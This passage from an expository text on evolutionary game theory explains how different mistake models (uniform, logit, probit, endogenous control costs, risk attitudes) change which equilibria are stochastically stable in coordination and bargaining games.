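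As before, a constant factor alone can't change which state is stable, but it can outweigh the exponents at any observable mistake rate. If mistakes near all-A have probability ε/1000, the odds of all-A against all-B are about 5.7 × 10¹¹ × ε³. At ε = 0.001, all-A is 571 times as common as all-B, but at ε = 0.00001, all-B is 1,750 times as common as all-A.

### Why every distribution is possible

The theorem covers any finite Markov chain. Each state has its own mistake rate, which affects only the moves out of that state. The transition probabilities vary continuously with the rates, positive rates make the chain irreducible, and zero rates give the unperturbed process. As the rates go to zero, the possible limits of the long-run distribution are exactly the stationary distributions of the unperturbed process.

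By continuity, every limit is stationary for the unperturbed process. To prove the converse, take the case in which the process leaves a state only through a mistake. Fix the sum of the mistake rates at some small number and vary how it is divided among the states. If every rate is positive, there is a single long-run distribution. If some rates are zero, the process eventually gets stuck in a state with a zero rate, so the states with positive rates have a long-run share of zero.

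Suppose some distribution q gives every state a positive share but is not one of these long-run distributions. The straight line from q through each long-run distribution can be extended until some state's share reaches zero. By Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, some division of the mistake rates would have the same proportions as the endpoint of its own line, so it would include a rate of zero. But then every state with a positive rate would have a long-run share of zero, and therefore a share of zero at the endpoint, so the proportions couldn't match. The long-run distributions therefore include every distribution that gives every state a positive share, however small the sum of the rates.

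Bergin and Lipman conclude that a prediction requires a theory of where mistakes come from, and they do not argue that every choice of rates is plausible. If mistakes are experiments, people at all-A have little reason to experiment, because they already earn the highest payoff in the game, while people at all-B might hope to reach all-A. If mistakes are errors of calculation, they should be more common in complicated situations.

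Even a strong effect of this kind may not change which equilibrium is selected. Suppose the probability of experimenting falls exponentially with the equilibrium payoff, so that it is ε⁸ near all-A and ε⁶ near all-B. The ratio of the exponents is 4/3, which is below 3/2, so all-B is still stable in a large population.

### Choosing how careful to be

In *Evolution and refinement with endogenous mistake probabilities*, van Damme and Weibull (2000) derive mistake rates from the effort needed to avoid mistakes. Each player chooses an intended action and a probability ε of making a mistake, and the effort of control reduces the player's payoff by δv(ε). The function v rises without limit as ε falls to zero, so no player eliminates mistakes completely. They then let δ, the weight of this effort relative to the game's payoffs, go to zero.

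If a mistake loses ℓ on average, the best choice of ε satisfies −v′(ε) = ℓ/δ. For example, if v(ε) = ε − log ε, this gives

ε = δ / (δ + ℓ).

In Bergin and Lipman's game, a player who deviates loses 4 at all-A and 6 at all-B, so as δ goes to zero, mistakes are 1.5 times as common at all-A as at all-B. Because the ratio is constant, it doesn't affect the resistances, and the more frequent mistakes make all-A even easier to leave. In every symmetric 2×2 coordination game, deviating from the risk-dominant equilibrium loses more than deviating from the other one. The risk-dominant equilibrium's basin of attraction is thus deeper as well as larger, as van Damme and Weibull put it.

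Asymmetric games need further conditions. Young's results carry over if different players' cost functions are similar enough, and if multiplying a loss by a constant changes the chosen mistake rate by at most a bounded factor. Under these conditions, all mistakes vanish at the same rate.

The assumption that perfect control is infinitely costly matters here. If v(ε) = ε log ε − ε + 1, perfect control costs only δ, and the best choice is ε = exp(−ℓ/δ). This is the logit form, in which mistakes that lose more payoff vanish faster. *Control costs and potential for spatial games* (2002) uses van Damme and Weibull's method to derive logit-like rules for games on weighted networks.

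Infinite cost is not sufficient by itself, though. Van Damme and Weibull consider a game in which two players get (5, 1) if both choose A, (2, 2) if both choose B, and (0, 0) otherwise. The equilibrium (A, A) is risk-dominant, but the second player loses only 1 by deviating from it, while either player loses 2 by deviating from (B, B). Van Damme and Weibull construct a cost function for which, at some values of δ, mistakes that lose 1 are vastly more common than mistakes that lose 2. The process selects (B, B) along one sequence of values of δ and (A, A) along another, so the long-run distribution has no limit.

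*Evolution with Endogenous Mutations* (2005) disputes the role of control costs, attributing the lower mistake rate at the risk-dominant equilibrium to the assumption that players base their level of care on payoff losses. A player who took more care when she earned more would make fewer mistakes at all-A than at all-B. But if her cost function were ε − log ε, the two rates would still differ only by a constant factor, and all-B would still be stable. The equilibrium where mistakes are rarer therefore depends on what players pay attention to, but whether the difference survives in the limit depends on the shape of the cost function.

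### Four ways to divide a surplus

Standard noise models can also disagree with one another. Young's model of marital property was a contract game, in which two sides receive the payoffs of an arrangement if they both propose it and nothing otherwise. Hwang and Newton (2014), in *A classification of bargaining solutions by evolutionary origin*, give an example with four arrangements, which pay (7, 5), (6, 6), (5, 7) and (0, 10). Each of the first three is a strict equilibrium, and three versions of the model each select a different one:

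- Two individuals under the logit rule select (6, 6). One mistake is enough to leave any equilibrium, and the cheapest mistake loses 6 there and 5 at the other two.
- Two populations of ten with uniform mistakes select (5, 7). Leaving it takes five mistakes, while leaving either of the others takes four. The second side is hard to tempt away because it already gets 7 out of a possible 10.
- Two populations of ten under the logit rule select (7, 5). Leaving it has a resistance of 26, compared with at most 24 for (6, 6) and 25 for (5, 7).

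In the last case, the path out of (7, 5) with the least resistance involves mistakes on both sides. Three people on the first side propose (0, 10), each losing 7. People on the second side then lose only 0.5 each by proposing (0, 10), and all ten do so, for a total resistance of 21 + 5 = 26. Hwang and Newton prove that in large populations, considering mistakes on only one side gives a close approximation to the least resistance.

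They then let the two sides choose from a fine grid of efficient divisions. If the first side gets t, the second gets f(t), where f is a decreasing, concave function. They compare uniform and logit mistakes, and also mistakes in any direction with mistakes in which people only ever demand more than their best response. The table shows the four results when f(t) = 11 − 0.11t², so that the first side can get at most 10 and the second at most 11:

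| mistakes | selected division | first side | second side |
|---|---|---|---|
| **uniform, only demanding more** | Nash: the product of the payoffs is highest | 5.77 | 7.33 |
| **uniform, any direction** | Kalai–Smorodinsky: both get the same fraction of their maximum | 6.18 | 6.80 |
| **logit, only demanding more** | egalitarian: both get the same amount | 6.44 | 6.44 |
| **logit, any direction** | a new solution, which Hwang and Newton call Q4 | 6.62 | 6.18 |

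If people can propose anything, the easiest way to leave a division starts with people on one side mistakenly proposing the other side's favourite. If s₁ and s₂ are the two sides' maximum payoffs, a fraction f/(f + s₂) of the first side or t/(t + s₁) of the second must make this mistake. Under uniform mistakes, the smaller fraction is the resistance per person. This resistance is largest at the division where the two fractions are equal, which is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

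Under the logit rule, a person on the first side loses t by making a mistake, and a person on the second side loses f. The resistance per person becomes the smaller of tf/(f + s₂) and tf/(t + s₁), and Q4 is the division that maximises it.

If people err only by demanding more, the easiest exit is to a neighbouring division and requires mistakes by about half of one side. Under the logit rule, the resistance per person is then close to half of the smaller payoff. This is largest when the payoffs are equal, so the equal-payoff division is selected. Under uniform mistakes, the fraction that must err is close to one half for either side, and the small differences between the two fractions lead to the Nash solution.

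In this example, Q4 gives more to the first side, although the second side has the higher maximum payoff and gets more under uniform mistakes. Hwang and Newton find that raising a player's maximum payoff can even reduce what she receives.

### When one side is more careful

Van Damme and Weibull also consider two populations that make mistakes at different rates. They use the earlier game, in which players choose between the opera and a football match. The opera gives the first population a payoff of 2 and the second a payoff of 1, and the football match gives the reverse. If both populations make uniform mistakes at the same rate, the two conventions tie.

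Suppose only the second population makes mistakes. The first population abandons the opera only if at least two thirds of its sample from the second are mistakes, but one third is enough for it to abandon the match. The opera is therefore stable, so the population that makes no mistakes gets its preferred convention. The same is true if both populations make mistakes but the first population's vanish faster.

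Under the logit rule with two individuals, greater precision has the opposite effect. Suppose the first person has precision cβ, with c above 1, and the second has precision β. At the opera, the second person loses 1 by deviating, so leaving has resistance 1. At the match, the first person's deviation has resistance c and the second person's has resistance 2. Both exceed 1, so the match is harder to leave and is the stable outcome. With equal precision, the person who gets only 1 at an equilibrium is more likely to deviate from it. The first person gets only 1 at the match, so her greater precision makes the equilibrium she likes less harder to leave.

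In large populations under the logit rule, this advantage disappears. Multiplying one population's precision by c has the same effect as multiplying its payoffs by c. By Hwang and Newton's approximation, the resistance per person of leaving a convention is the product of its two payoffs, times a factor that is the same for both conventions. The change in precision multiplies both products by c, so the opera and the match remain tied. In other contract games with two conventions, the one with the larger product of payoffs is stable for any c.

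### When the size of a loss matters

Even in symmetric games with two actions, different noise models can select different equilibria if payoffs are not linear in the number of people who choose an action. Sandholm's *Revision Protocols, Orders of Limits, and Stochastic Stability* gives the example of a stag hunt in a large population. The payoff from hunting hare is always 2, and the payoff from hunting stag is sx², where x is the share of people who hunt stag.

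Under uniform mistakes, only the sizes of the two basins of attraction matter. Stag is the best response when x is above √(2/s), so the population selects stag if s is above 8. The logit rule adds up the payoff losses from the mistakes along the path between equilibria, which lowers the threshold to 6. The probit rule adds up the squares of these losses, which lowers it to about 5.4. At s = 7, for example, the population selects stag under the logit and probit rules but hare under uniform mistakes.

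Sandholm also considered rules under which a mistake's probability depends only on the payoff lost and its resistance never falls as the loss grows. An action is stable under all of these rules exactly when, for each d ≥ 0, the range of x where its payoff is higher by more than d is at least as large as the range where the other action's is. In the stag hunt, stag meets this condition if s is at least 8, and hare meets it if s is at most 4. For s between 4 and 8, the prediction depends on the rule.

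If payoffs are linear, as they are when people meet at random, the condition reduces to risk dominance. Bergin and Lipman's game has linear payoffs, so uniform mistakes, the logit rule and the probit rule all select all-B. The dynamics can select all-A only if the probability of a mistake depends on something other than the payoff lost.

### Rules that can be mixed

Real populations probably contain people who follow different rules. *Building Stable Conventions* (Newton, 2018) uses a condition from Peski (2010) to show when these differences don't affect which equilibrium is selected. The condition compares how hard it is to switch away from a favoured action with how hard it is to switch to it in a roughly opposite situation.

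Suppose there are two actions, F (favoured) and G, and one player revises at a time. Peski proved that everyone playing F is stochastically stable if the following condition holds for every pair of profiles such that everyone who plays G in the first plays F in the second. If a player plays F in the first profile and G in the second, her switch to G in the first must have at least as much resistance as her switch to F in the second.

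The workers' effort game meets the condition on any network, with low effort as the favoured action. A worker with d neighbours, m of whom choose high effort, loses 3d − 5m by switching from low to high. If m of them choose low effort instead, she loses 2d − 5m by switching from high to low. The second loss is always smaller, and it falls further as more neighbours choose low effort. All-low is therefore stable on every network under uniform mistakes, as the potential function already showed for the logit rule. Other states may tie with it under uniform mistakes, as both-high did for two workers.

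The condition still holds if a player sometimes follows one rule and sometimes another, as long as each rule meets it. The resistance of a switch is then the smaller of its resistances under the two rules. Whichever rule makes the switch to G easier makes the opposite switch to F at least as easy. Newton proves that the condition also holds when different players use different rules and when they revise independently at the same time.

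All-low therefore remains stable even if each worker has her own β or makes mistakes that vanish at her own rate. The same is not guaranteed in the opera game, because the first person's payoffs favour the opera and the second person's favour the match. Bergin and Lipman's rates violate the condition in a different way. B is the favoured action only if switching from B to A near all-B is at least as hard as switching from A to B near all-A, but the resistances are 1 and a, respectively. The condition is sufficient for stability but not necessary, since it fails as soon as a exceeds 1, while all-B remains stable in large populations until a reaches 3/2.

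Alós-Ferrer and Netzer keep the choice rule fixed and vary the revision process. They call a profile robustly stochastically stable if it is stable whichever groups of players can revise together and however players break ties. They give a version of the radius–coradius test for this property. Their earlier result on potential maximisers under the logit rule required supermodular games, but under uniform mistakes the weaker condition of strategic complementarity is enough.

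### Rare mistakes or large populations first

Stochastic stability analysis holds the population size fixed and lets the mistake rate go to zero. One could instead let the population grow without limit at a fixed mistake rate, and then let the mistake rate go to zero. Sandholm proved that in two-action games where everyone follows the same noisy best-response rule, both orders select the same states, as does taking the two limits together. Staudigl (2012), in *Stochastic stability in asymmetric binary choice coordination games*, called the general effect of the order an open question. He also doubted that these methods could produce a robust theory of equilibrium selection.

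The order can matter if people imitate one another. Sandholm illustrates this with a game in which action X has a payoff of 3 against Y and 1 against itself, while Y has a payoff of 2 against X and 1 against itself. In equilibrium, two thirds of the population play X. A person revising her action usually picks someone at random and copies that person with a probability proportional to that person's payoff. With probability ε, she instead switches actions regardless of payoffs.

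If ε is fixed and the population size N grows, play stays close to a mixture of the two actions. But if N is fixed and ε goes to zero, chance eventually eliminates one action. Players can't copy an action that nobody is using, so only a mistake can bring it back, which takes a time of order 1/ε. The time it takes to lose an action stays bounded as ε falls, so in the limit the population spends all its time in states where everyone plays the same action. The odds of all-X against all-Y grow roughly like exp(0.26N), so a large population spends nearly all its time in all-X, even though all-X isn't an equilibrium.

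With a hundred people, play is still usually near the mixture at ε = 10⁻⁵, but at ε = 10⁻⁷ the population spends most of its time at all-X. Adding one person who always plays X and another who always plays Y makes the two orders agree, because both actions are then always available to copy.

### Attitudes to risk

Players' attitudes to risk can also reverse the selection, without any change in the mistake rates. Mohammadi and colleagues show this for a population whose members all value uncertain payoffs by the formula described earlier, in which a higher b means a greater taste for risk. One of their examples is Bergin and Lipman's game with every payoff halved, so that all-A pays 4 and all-B pays 3. A player prefers A if the share of people who play it is above

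(e^(3b) − 1) / (e^(4b) − e^(2b) + e^(3b) − 1).

This threshold is 0.6 for risk-neutral players (b = 0) and falls as they become more risk-seeking. Under uniform mistakes, a large population selects all-A if the threshold is below one half, which happens when b exceeds 0.28. A player with b = 0.28 values a coin toss between 4 and 0 at about 2.54, compared with 2 for a risk-neutral player.

Under the logit rule, the sizes of the losses matter too, and the rule selects all-A only if b exceeds 0.42. For b between 0.28 and 0.42, uniform mistakes select all-A and the logit rule selects all-B. Risk dominance no longer guarantees the same selection under every rule because these players' valuations are no longer linear in the share who play A.

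Mohammadi and colleagues prove that both rules have such a cutoff in every symmetric 2×2 coordination game where one equilibrium has the higher payoff and the other's action has the higher worst-case payoff. A large population selects the higher-payoff equilibrium above the cutoff and the safer one below it. If one equilibrium has both advantages, it is stable for every b under both rules. For example, all-A would have both if A yielded 4 against A and 1 against B, while B yielded 0 against A and 2 against B.
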